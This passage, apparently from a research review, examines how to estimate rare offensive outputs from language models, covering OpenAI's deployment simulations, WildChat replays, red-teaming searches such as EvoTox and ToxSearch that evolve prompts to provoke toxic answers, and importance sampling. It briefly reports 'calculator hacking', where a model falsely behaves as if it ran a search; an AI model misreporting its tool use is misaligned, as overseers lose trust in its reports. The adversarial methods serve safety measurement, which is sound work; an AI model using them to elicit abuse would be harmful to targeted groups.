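Together the two categories made up about 102 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, or roughly one in 1,000. The detectors classified answers by their content, and the published rates combine abuse that a user requested, such as dialogue for a villain, with abuse that nobody requested. Unprovoked insults must therefore be rarer than one in 1,000, but readers cannot tell from the study how much rarer.

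Some flagged answers may not have been violations. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced a poor score for hate on its adversarial test to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies allow such translations. The detector may also miss some stereotypes. It would count a crude generalisation about a nationality as hate if it classified the statement as demeaning, but it would probably pass a safety warning like those in AI Overviews, because it checks one answer at a time.

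The rates also changed a great deal between versions. The rate of hateful outputs more than tripled from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, halved with GPT-5.2 and then doubled with GPT-5.4, so each model's rate was a poor estimate of the next one's.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In all three releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate of hateful outputs would rise or fall. For harassment, it predicted the direction correctly in two releases but not for GPT-5.4, where the actual rate rose by only 13%. It predicted levels less accurately, and its harassment forecasts were too low by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 every time. Chance cannot explain this gap, since a rate of 36.5 per 100,000 in some 200,000 replays means about 73 cases, with a standard error of about 12%.

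An error this steady is fairly easy to correct for. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast by the average of the two earlier factors would have given about 68 cases of harassment per 100,000, compared with the 63.4 that occurred. Because the error is steady, it is also safer to compare a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one than with the old one's real traffic. The paper does this when it forecasts whether a rate will rise or fall.

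Across all 20 categories, the forecasts and the actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, based on 60 pairs from three releases. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's page. The correlation overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some behaviours are always hundreds of times as common as others, and any forecast that puts them in the right order will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

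Williams and colleagues tested that second forecast against the assumption that nothing would change, scoring each method by how unlikely the actual counts were under its forecasts. The simulation did no better on average (p = 0.66), and it had the better score in 11 of 20 categories. It came closer in eight of the 11 categories where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where the change was smaller.

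Common behaviours dominate this kind of score. Fabricated facts, false claims about tools and a fault called calculator hacking account for most of the result. The simulation's gain on hate and its loss on harassment nearly cancel, so the test is weak evidence about offensive language.

The largest error was also for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments rather than to changes in what users ask. An insult in an ordinary chat depends much less on tools, so errors this large seem less likely for offensive language. The six forecasts in the table were all within a factor of two.

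The simulation was also compared with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations that had made earlier models misbehave. The set covers nine categories of disallowed content, so there were 27 rises or falls to predict over three releases. In 13 of these cases, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those 13 changes (92%), while the Challenging Prompts correctly predicted seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, including those the Challenging Prompts do not cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of that size.

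The 92% figure applies only to large changes, a restriction that the summary at the top of The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* omits. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the Challenging Prompts 16 times, a much smaller gap than for large changes alone.

Offensive language does not explain even the larger gap. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not predict any change. For hate and harassment, the Challenging Prompts predicted the right direction in all six comparisons and the simulation did so in five. To turn their scores into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the scores and real rates of three earlier models. The results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers, were mixed.

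| Source of the estimate | Hate | Harassment |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | 25.1 | 36.5 |
| Challenging Prompts | 18.6 | 47.6 |
| GPT-5.2's rate, unchanged | 17.8 | 56.0 |
| Actual rate after release | 39.0 | 63.4 |

All three methods underestimated both hate and harassment. The simulation came closest on hate and was furthest off on harassment. Unlike the Challenging Prompts alone, it can produce a rate without several earlier releases to calibrate it. It is therefore more useful for a new kind of failure than for hate and harassment, where OpenAI already has data from earlier releases.

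These forecasts may not all count as genuine predictions. The researchers preregistered (publicly filed in advance) their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, well after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The original forecasts did not clearly beat either rival (p = 0.64 against no change and 0.13 against the Challenging Prompts). In the final analysis the simulation beats the Challenging Prompts at p = 0.047, but that analysis includes a correction made after the team had seen the results, and Williams and colleagues say the result should not be treated as confirmation.

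### Checking the forecasts after release

Measurement after release avoids the errors of simulation because the answers, users and tools are all real. For GPT-5.4, the researchers sampled conversations from a two-week period that began a week after launch. But a user has already read an offensive answer by the time anyone finds it.

A deployed model also has no single fixed rate of offensive outputs. Williams and colleagues compared rates from week to week and found that the typical category varied more within the life of a single model than between models. Updates to the models' instructions explain some of this variation, and changes in what users were asking may explain some too. The largest changes, however, were bigger between models than within them. A forecast of 25 hateful answers per 100,000 is best read as an average over some weeks of shifting traffic.

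OpenAI now publishes such forecasts at launch. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) estimates that 8.6 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, would violate the harassment policy. This rate is not comparable with the one measured for GPT-5.4, which was about seven times as high, because OpenAI changed its simulation in between. The card also compares simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and finds no significant change in harassment.

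To test the simulation, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5 and compared the resulting rates with the real ones. The median error for disallowed content was a factor of 1.2. This is encouraging, but the test leaves out changes in users between one model and the next, which can make a real forecast less accurate. OpenAI did not check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because changes to the simulation had made a fair comparison infeasible. It promised to make such checks possible in future cards. Until it does, the public evidence for the accuracy of these forecasts comes mainly from the GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 releases.

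Safeguards that block bad outputs also limit what monitoring can show about how a model would behave without them, as OpenAI notes.

### Replaying public conversations

Everything so far depends on private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered users free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to release their anonymised chats. The researchers took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer.

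Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These predictions are imprecise, but the WildChat prompts were two or three years old and came from people using much weaker models.

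In a companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat rates and real ones across five models and 19 categories. They report that 95% of the predictions fell within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. Errors were much larger for six categories connected with tools and long tasks, which makes sense because about two-thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages. Hate and harassment were not among the six.

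Outside researchers usually cannot see the private reasoning that a model writes before its answer. OpenAI's detectors read this reasoning to recognise deception, but outsiders do not need it to recognise a slur, so lacking it matters little for measuring offensive language. In the paper, hiding the reasoning raised the average error for the deception categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that was not statistically significant.

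Because WildChat is public, anyone can replay the same prompts with models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll tested 15 models from four companies on 10,000 prompts each and used an OpenAI model to judge which answers were misaligned. They acknowledge that this judge might favour other OpenAI models, although a second judge, also from OpenAI, produced almost the same ranking. A comparison of this size can rank models only on common faults, because an offensive output that occurs once in 100,000 answers would most likely not appear among a given model's 10,000.

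### The rarest behaviour a replay can detect

Every replay has a detection floor, the lowest prevalence that its sample and detector can reliably reveal. OpenAI's publications give two figures for this floor, one almost six times the other.

The higher one comes from the preregistration. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misaligned behaviour at or above a threshold of about 0.003% of answers. To calculate the threshold, they assumed that their audit would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new types and accepted a 5% risk of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. If N is the sample size and θ the prevalence, the threshold is the smallest θ for which

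P(fewer than 10 cases in N answers) ≤ 0.005

This requires an expected count, Nθ, of about 20. With N at about 700,000 answers, the rate θ is 0.00286%, or one answer in 35,000. The audit found no new type.

The lower figure appears on OpenAI's own page, which warns that the method "can't be expected to measure" behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The page does not explain how OpenAI derived this limit. The most likely explanation is that each forecast used about 200,000 conversations from the previous model, so a behaviour at that rate would appear once on average.

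The two figures therefore measure different things. If a behaviour occurs once in 35,000 conversations, an audit of 700,000 is almost certain to contain enough cases for somebody to notice it, even if nobody knew to look for it. If it occurs once in 200,000, a detector built to find it has a 63% chance of finding at least one case in 200,000 replays, but a single case is a very poor basis for estimating a rate. The 700,000 conversations were also real traffic, collected after release. The ten-case rule would give a threshold of one in 10,000 if it were applied to 200,000 replays before release.

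The simulation's forecasts can be inaccurate near the lowest rate it can measure. For GPT-5.4, it forecast extremism at 1.3 per 100,000, or about two cases in 200,000 replays, but the actual rate was 4.6 per 100,000. Forecasts below 1.3 per 100,000 are uninformative, partly because the researchers add half a case to each count to avoid predicting a rate of exactly zero. The formula is (K + ½)/(N + 1) for K cases in N answers. With no cases in 200,000 replays, the forecast is one in 400,000, whether the true rate is one in a million or one in a billion.

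For a behaviour with a true prevalence of one in a million, a developer would again need about 3 million replays for a 95% chance of seeing it once and 25 million for a standard error of 20%. The ten-case rule, which gives a 99.5% chance of at least ten cases, would require about 20 million replays, 100 times the sample behind each forecast. OpenAI could easily find enough conversations, since ChatGPT received that many messages in about 11 minutes in June 2025, although the exclusions would lengthen the wait. The expense would come from generating 20 million answers with a reasoning model and having another reasoning model read each one twice, once for hate and once for harassment. A cheaper detector could screen the answers first if it missed few real cases and did not raise too many false alarms.

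Outsiders face a firmer limit on how rare a behaviour they can detect. WildChat holds about a million conversations, so replaying each one once would produce, on average, one case of a one-in-a-million behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll used 100,000 conversations, so a single case corresponds to a rate of one in 100,000. In a sample of that size, a behaviour needs a true rate of about three in 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

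Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions could replay risky conversations more often than they occur and then correct the estimate for the imbalance. This would detect rarer failures without tens of millions of replays, but only for risks that somebody can already recognise in a conversation, and not for failures that only a new product feature makes possible. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a million ordinary replays have about a 90% chance of missing it, so OpenAI keeps its adversarial tests for failures this rare.

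## Provoking offensive outputs with adversarial prompts

If a model gives an offensive answer once in ten million ordinary outputs, a tester who samples ordinary traffic needs about 30 million answers for a 95% chance of seeing one. If the tester can find a prompt on which the same model fails one time in ten, 29 answers are enough for the same chance. This difference is the main argument for adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail.

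A single example can also be enough to start fixing a model. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) provoked a chatbot into telling a joke about dyslexic people, then found 546 copies of the joke in its training data. A developer could delete those copies before training the next version, but even a precise estimate of how common offensive outputs are would not have led anyone to them.

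### RealToxicityPrompts and the worst of 25 answers

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the best-known early test, *RealToxicityPrompts*, around a fixed collection of prompts. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored each one with Perspective API, a Google classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. They kept 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. About 22,000 of the 100,000 prompts were themselves toxic, with scores of at least 0.5. The five models tested, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, simply continued the text and were not chatbots.

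The researchers sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt and reported two measures. The expected maximum toxicity is the score of the most toxic continuation, averaged over all prompts. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more. GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.52 on non-toxic ones, and its toxicity probabilities were 87% and 50%. On non-toxic prompts, all five models had a toxicity probability of at least 44%.

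Both measures rise with the number of draws, even if the model stays the same. Let F(t) be the probability that one continuation of a given prompt scores at most t. The probability that k independent continuations all do so is F(t)ᵏ, which gives

expected maximum of k draws = ∫₀¹ (1 − F(t)ᵏ) dt

F(t) is never above 1, so a larger k can only lower F(t)ᵏ and raise the expected maximum. Suppose a continuation of some prompt scores 0.9 with probability 4% and 0.1 otherwise.

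| Draws | Chance of at least one toxic continuation | Expected maximum toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.13 |
| 10 | 34% | 0.37 |
| 25 | 64% | 0.61 |
| 100 | 98% | 0.89 |

Gehman and colleagues saw the same growth when the models generated text without a prompt. GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100. Most of the five models passed 0.9 within 1,000 texts.

Scores from studies with different numbers of draws are therefore not comparable. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual test of the same kind, used ten draws per prompt. It also reported the average toxicity of all continuations, which does not rise with the number of draws.

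A recent replication illustrates how much the choice of measure matters. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) gave GPT-2 prompts from the same collection but sampled only one continuation for each. About 4.2% of the continuations of non-toxic prompts were toxic, whereas Gehman and colleagues had reported a 48% probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 draws. These figures are compatible. If every prompt carried a 4.2% risk, 25 draws would produce at least one toxic continuation 66% of the time, and we would expect a lower figure, such as 48%, if some prompts were much riskier than others. However, the two studies used different samples of prompts, so this is only weak evidence of unequal risk.

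Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts in the collection that drew at least one continuation with a score of 0.9 from every model. Many of these prompts were toxic, but the innocuous ones often contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase. At least 10% of the 1,225 came from unreliable news sites or from Reddit communities that Reddit had banned or quarantined. Blocking a list of swearwords and slurs lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts only from 48% to 43%, while further training on non-toxic text lowered it to 23%.

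### Having one model write questions for another

Perez and colleagues wanted prompts that nobody had to write or collect, so they used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, to generate questions for a chatbot based on the same model. To detect offensive replies, they trained a smaller version of Gopher, with 1.4 billion parameters, on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots.

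They first asked Gopher for a list of questions to ask someone, and sampled until they had 500,000 different ones. The detector flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. It classed only 2.3% of the questions as offensive, and by the paper's breakdown, inoffensive questions drew most of the offensive replies (3.1 of the 3.7 percentage points).

The researchers then tried three ways of making the questions more effective. They showed Gopher earlier questions as examples, favouring those that had worked, or fine-tuned it on the successful ones. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewarded Gopher for questions that drew offensive replies and penalised it for moving too far from its starting point. The table compares the results with those for questions that people were paid to write to provoke chatbots. Its last column gives the share of the questions' three-word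 sequences that were unique, a rough measure of variety.

| How the questions were written | Offensive replies | Unique sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| Request with successful examples | 7.7% | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strongest penalty | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, weakest penalty | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Paid people | 11.7% | 69.1% |

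The most successful method also produced the most repetitive questions. With the weakest penalty, 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because the chatbot answered badly when asked what it would do if nobody could see it. A tester who looked only at the success rate would choose this method and mostly find the same fault repeatedly.

To look for bias, Perez and colleagues had Gopher generate 10,000 group names and 100,000 question templates with a slot for a group's name. Many of the templates were hostile. They compared the share of offensive replies for each group. The chatbot was often offensive about white men and other majority groups, and favourable about Jainists and Sufi Muslims. The researchers suspected that its hand-written instructions made it prefer minority groups whose values matched them. Some of the generated groups, such as gnomes, were useless, and the researchers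 recommended that people review any bias found this way.

They also generated 4,000 whole conversations with each of several methods. The more of the chatbot's previous replies had been offensive, the more likely the next one was to be offensive. This is consistent with what seems to have happened with Tencent's Yuanbao. A test with one question per conversation would miss this effect.

### Searches against newer models

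Openly hostile requests now elicit offensive outputs much less often. *TriEval* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Claude Haiku refused every adversarial prompt in its toxicity test, including a request for a message telling someone they were worthless. This is some evidence that post-training works on obvious requests, but little evidence about whether it works on subtler ones.

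Some adversarial prompts still work. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026), which looks for the parts of a prompt that cause toxic answers, the open model OLMo gave toxic answers 0.6% of the time on a sample from RealToxicityPrompts. The riskiest prompt for a LLaMA model produced toxic text in 27 of 100 draws, but in only 3 of 100 draws from OLMo. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports much higher figures for toxic prompts, with toxicity probabilities of 98.4% for Gemma 7B and 99.5% for Mistral 7B. The models' replies to non-toxic prompts were generally non-toxic.

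Automated searches adapt their prompts to the model under test. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025) describes one called EvoTox. It starts with a question from a public collection, which a second language model rephrases in five ways to provoke racist, homophobic, sexist, insulting or generally toxic answers. The model under test answers each version, and Perspective API scores the answers for toxicity. The version with the highest-scoring answer starts the next round, unless the previous question's answer scored higher. A search of ten rounds uses 50 tests.

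Corbo and colleagues ran each version of this search 100 times on four models, the largest being DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters. A randomly chosen EvoTox run found a more toxic answer than a run of any rival method more than 90% of the time. One rival, AutoDAN, which generates jailbreaks automatically, had the lowest refusal rate of all, but the answers it elicited were much less toxic. A model can evidently comply with a jailbreak without being very offensive, so the success rates in jailbreak research are a poor measure of offensive language.

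In preliminary experiments, the average best toxicity score levelled off at about 0.35, below the 0.5 that Gehman and colleagues required before calling a text toxic. But 30 psychologists and psychotherapists, rating a sample of the answers from 1 to 5, gave an average of 4.5 to answers to the evolved questions and 1.6 to answers to the original questions. The experts probably recognised abuse that the classifier underrated, although they judged only 30 answers of each kind.

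The racist and homophobic rephrasings won most often, with shares of up to about 32% and 30%. An even split would give each of the five categories 20%. Corbo and colleagues conclude that racism and homophobia are the models' most common weaknesses. This may be right, but Gehman and colleagues warn that toxicity classifiers overrate the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority, which would favour these two categories.

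*ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) also searches for prompts, keeping a population of them and combining the best ones. Small changes of wording worked more reliably than complete rewrites, which the target, Llama 3.1 8B, refused more often. When the researchers tried the best prompts on other models, toxicity scores fell by roughly half in most cases.

Part of that fall may be due to chance rather than to the other models. ToxSearch scores each prompt on a single answer, so some of its best prompts may have scored well by luck. Suppose a search tries 10,000 prompts that each have a 1% chance of producing an offensive answer. About 100 will produce one and look like successes, but if each of those 100 is tried once more, only about one will do so again. Testers can avoid this mistake with little extra computation by drawing several new answers to the selected prompts before reporting how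 well those prompts work.

Adversarial prompts are more reliable for comparing models, since every model can receive the same ones. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares models that reason before answering with conventional models of the same size. The toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 13.6% for DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a reasoning model, and 6.6% for its baseline. On adversarial prompts, the probabilities were 36.3% and 28.1%. The reasoning models also gave stereotyped answers more often. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) makes a similar comparison with newer OpenAI models, including GPT-5-nano, by asking for something good, neutral or hostile about each identity group on a list.

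Most published results of this kind are for open models, many of them small and some several years old. EvoTox was not tried on any closed model. The results show that the methods work, but they are weak evidence of how easily anyone could provoke the chatbots most people use in 2026.

### What a success rate leaves out

The Gopher chatbot had a failure rate of 3.7% or 42.3% depending on how Perez and colleagues generated the questions. Neither is its prevalence of offensive outputs. If s(x) is the share of a test that consists of prompt x and r(x) is the per-prompt risk, the test measures

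success rate = Σₓ s(x) r(x)

while prevalence depends on q(x), the share of real traffic that consists of x. A tester who selects risky prompts makes s(x) much larger than q(x) where r(x) is high, which is the purpose of the exercise. RealToxicityPrompts has the same property, because Gehman and colleagues deliberately included far more toxic text than people normally encounter online.

A developer with access to traffic logs can use a family of prompts found by adversarial search to set a lower bound on the prevalence of offensive outputs. The prevalence must be at least the family's share of traffic times the average risk on those prompts. Suppose the model fails on 40% of them. If they make up one in two million messages, they contribute 0.2 offensive outputs per million messages. If they make up one in 10,000, they contribute 40 per million and need urgent attention. An outside tester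 would find the same 40% failure rate in both cases and usually can't tell which one applies.

In OpenAI's study, success rates on difficult prompts also predicted large changes in disallowed content between models less accurately than deployment simulation did (54% correct, compared with 92%). For hate and harassment, however, they were no less accurate.

### Failures too rare to matter and failures the search misses

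Jones and colleagues make a more basic objection to searches that optimise prompts, which is that the resulting prompts may be nothing like what users send. Such a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss others because it explores the wrong kind of prompt or stops before it reaches the worst one. They still use automated red teaming, and generated some of their own test prompts with a method based on that of Perez and colleagues. Perez is an author of both papers.

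The first problem is more serious for some prompts than for others. Some attacks use strings of characters that no ordinary user would type. EvoTox's questions are more natural, and 81 people who compared samples found them more fluent than jailbreak prompts and only slightly less fluent than the original questions. A failure can also stop being rare once somebody publicises it, as with Google's AI Overviews. Low current use is therefore a poor reason to ignore a prompt that hostile users are likely to find and share.

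The objection that adversarial tests miss failures is harder to answer. Early versions of ToxSearch settled on a single topic and found no toxic answers, which a careless tester might have taken as evidence that the model was safe. Surana and colleagues tested DExperts, a method for reducing toxic output that steers a model's choice of tokens towards those favoured by a model trained on non-toxic text and away from those favoured by one trained on toxic text. With DExperts, GPT-2 produced no toxic continuations of their RealToxicityPrompts sample, but 1.5% of its continuations were toxic on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of prejudiced statements that avoid slurs. The true share may be higher, because classifiers are worse at recognising prejudice in polite language.

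A search for the most toxic individual answers would probably also have missed the stereotypes in AI Overviews, because they are visible only when answers about different nationalities are compared. The group comparisons of Perez and colleagues come closer to detecting such stereotypes, but their detector would have to score a safety warning as worse than a reassuring answer.

The best reply to Jones and colleagues is that a tester needs examples of a failure to study its severity or cause. The failures behind a rate of one in a million could be curt replies or death wishes. Perez and colleagues collected 18,444 offensive replies from the Gopher chatbot, enough to sort the questions that prompted them into 100 clusters and to find phrases associated with offensive replies. For example, 82% of replies containing "an idiot" were offensive. Of the 100 phrases most associated with offensive replies,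 37 did not appear in the conversations that people had written to provoke chatbots. If one in a million outputs in a developer's traffic were offensive, the developer would need about 18 billion outputs to collect 18,444 examples.

Still, the causes of failure that a search finds may differ from those in ordinary use. Teaching the chatbot to answer questions about invisibility politely would have sharply reduced the success rate of the most effective method in 2022, but it would have helped ordinary users only as far as they asked such questions or the training also improved answers to other questions. To measure how much a repair helps ordinary users, the developer has to estimate the risk on ordinary prompts before and after it. If that risk is around one in a million, each estimate by direct sampling takes tens of millions of outputs.

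## Estimating very small probabilities by rare-event sampling

With direct sampling, a tester looking for a one-in-a-million failure spends nearly all the effort on harmless outputs. Engineers and physicists have had the same problem for decades. Engineers can't build a million bridges to learn how often one collapses, and a physicist's simulation of a molecule may run for a very long time before it changes shape. Both fields solve this by deliberately making the rare event common, recording exactly how much more common they made it, and correcting the estimate for the difference.

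Rare-event sampling draws outputs from a distribution that makes failures more common. The tester knows how far this distribution departs from the original, so they can correct for the difference and estimate the true probability of failure. In favourable cases, this takes a few hundred outputs instead of more than a million. Adversarial testing also makes failures more common, but it doesn't track how far it departs from the original distribution, so testers can't convert its success rates into a failure rate for ordinary users.

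Researchers have tried these methods on language models since 2024. The main studies measured compliance with harmful requests, unreadable prose, runaway answers and mistakes in arithmetic. None measured offensive language as a separate category.

### Correcting for an altered model

Importance sampling is the simplest of these methods. Take one prompt, and let P(y) be the probability that the original model answers it with y. Let h(y) be 1 if the detector labels y as offensive and 0 otherwise. The per-prompt risk r is

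r = Σ P(y) h(y)

with the sum running over all possible answers. Now suppose that an altered model gives the answer y with probability A(y). Multiplying and dividing each term by A(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

r = Σ A(y) × [P(y)/A(y)] × h(y)

This second sum is an average over the altered model's answers. A tester can therefore draw k answers from the altered model, give each one the weight w(y) = P(y)/A(y), and estimate the risk as

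estimate of r = (1/k) × [w(y₁)h(y₁) + … + w(yₖ)h(yₖ)]

The tester can calculate each weight because both models assign a probability to every token of the answer. The estimate equals r on average over many repetitions of the test, provided the altered model can produce every offensive answer that the original can.

Suppose the original model answers some prompt offensively once in 10,000 draws, and the altered model does so in 20% of draws. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 100 will be offensive, with a mean weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. Adding 100 weights of that size and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the true probability. In 500 draws from the original model, the expected number of offensive answers is 0.05, so about 95% of such tests would find none.

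The precision of the estimate depends on how much the weights vary. Let a be the share of the altered model's answers that are offensive, and let c be the standard deviation of those answers' weights divided by their mean. Then

relative standard error = √(((1 + c²)/a − 1)/k)

The table applies this formula to the example, with a = 20% and k = 500.

| Variation in the weights (c) | Relative standard error | Direct draws needed for the same error |
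|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1.25 million |
| 3 | 31% | 100,000 |
| 10 | 100% | 10,000 |

If all the weights are equal, 500 draws give as precise an estimate as 1.25 million ordinary draws, but the error is as large as the estimate when a few answers account for most of the total weight.

The ideal altered model would give only offensive answers, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every weight would then equal the risk, r, so a single draw would give r exactly. But building such a model requires knowing r in advance, so researchers use an approximation.

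Long answers make the approximation harder because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, a modest difference between two models. If the sum of the logarithms is roughly normal, the weights of 10-token answers have a standard deviation of about 0.7 times their mean. For 300-token answers, the standard deviation is about 400 times the mean, so 500 draws would be useless.

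### From single tokens to whole answers

Wu and Hilton (2024) began this line of work for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used models with one, two or four layers, far smaller than any chatbot. They varied the prompt rather than sampling different outputs, and always took the model's most probable next token. The prompts were strings of random tokens of eight kinds, such as English words or pieces of computer code. The rare event was that the model's most probable next token would be one particular token.

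To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind through each model. They selected target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for direct sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

Two versions of importance sampling gave the best estimates. Both used the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive it is to each part of the prompt, to find prompts that made the target token more likely. The version that treated each position in the prompt separately worked better on the smaller models, while the version that accounted for combinations of tokens worked better on the larger ones.

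Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the probabilities without having to find any failures. They took the model's internal state just before its final step, split it into two parts, and assumed that the parts vary independently. They could then combine any first part with any second part, which turned 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method beat direct sampling but not importance sampling.

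The researchers acknowledge that a single token is an unrealistic target, because a developer worried about one particular word could filter it out. Angell and colleagues extended importance sampling to whole answers. They kept the prompt fixed and created the altered model by shifting the original's internal activity as it wrote, which made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. The shift requires no further training, and its strength is adjustable. A strong shift produces more harmful answers, but many are ones the original would hardly ever give, so the weights become uneven.

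The researchers limited the weights in two ways. First, they mixed the two models' probabilities at every token. If the original supplies a tenth of the mixture, no token's ratio can exceed 10. Second, they had the altered model write only the opening of an answer and the original finish it. Every token after the switch has a ratio of 1, so only the opening affects the weight. This helps a lot if the opening is enough to get the original model to produce the harmful answer.

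They chose the settings automatically. They generated answers under many random settings, kept the harmful ones, and weighted them to reflect how often the original model would produce them. They then selected the settings that made those answers most probable. They used 10% of the prompts for this step and applied the selected settings in all the estimates. For every model, these settings gave smaller errors than the other strengths of alteration they tried.

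### What the comparison with direct sampling covers

Angell and colleagues tested the method on 313 harmful requests from the public StrongREJECT collection, without any jailbreaks. The five open models were Qwen2.5-7B, Olmo-3-7B, Phi-4 and two versions of Llama. A judge model scored each answer by how much it would help someone carry out the request. For each request, they compared 1,000 answers sampled from the altered model with 10,000 from the original.

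Most of the estimates agreed. The researchers report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 draws were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. This saving is the ratio of the 10,000 direct draws to the 500 or 1,000 altered ones, so it is not an upper limit. It should grow as the failure becomes rarer, provided the importance weights stay even.

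However, the comparison is weak evidence for the lowest probabilities. If the true risk is one in 10,000, 10,000 direct draws contain one harmful answer on average. A tester who saw exactly one would have a 95% interval from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800, and very different estimates would fall within it.

The comparison also left out every request for which the direct draws produced no harmful answer, which was about 73% of them for Phi-4. Those requests generally have the lowest risks, and testers need the method most for them. For example, one request was for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, and the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. Direct sampling would need about 200 billion draws on average to produce one such answer, so it is not a practical way to check whether the estimate is right.

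The researchers also measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts), two failures that occur without a harmful request. They tested two models using 20 leading questions for each failure. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for sycophancy, which was rarer.

This second experiment is more relevant to unprovoked insults, since the prompts were innocent. But the researchers still had to choose questions that tended to cause the failure, because on a typical prompt the risk would have been too small to check with the computing power they had.

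The method requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can use it only on open models. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend it to reasoning models and to conversations, but did not test either extension. In a conversation, the weights in the formula multiply from turn to turn, so they would probably become more uneven as the conversation grew longer.

In a 2026 forum post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri claim a larger saving in rollouts, or generated answers. They blended the open model Qwen 3 4B with a version altered to refuse less, and measured how often different blends complied with harmful requests. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as the share of the original model rose, so they extended the line to estimate the original's rate. For instance, if a blend that is 50% original complies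 10% of the time and one that is 70% original complies 1% of the time, the line predicts a rate of about one in 3,000 for the original model.

The figure of 30 comes from a test of how well each method sorted prompts, not how accurately it estimated rates. Pernice and Aranguri took prompts on which the model never complied in 100 attempts, and tested how well each method could separate those on which it complied at least once in 100,000 attempts from those on which it never did. A method could overestimate every rate tenfold and still sort the prompts perfectly. Their method beat a version of importance sampling that drew from the fully altered model, without the mixing or switching that Angell and colleagues used. The straight line was observed in one pair of models, and the researchers warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

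### Tilting the distribution and editing answers

Dorman and colleagues borrowed a different method from statistical physics. It doesn't require a second model. Instead, the tester picks an observable, a number φ(y) that can be calculated for any answer, and tilts the model's distribution towards extreme values of it:

P_λ(y) = P(y) × exp(−λφ(y)) / Z(λ)

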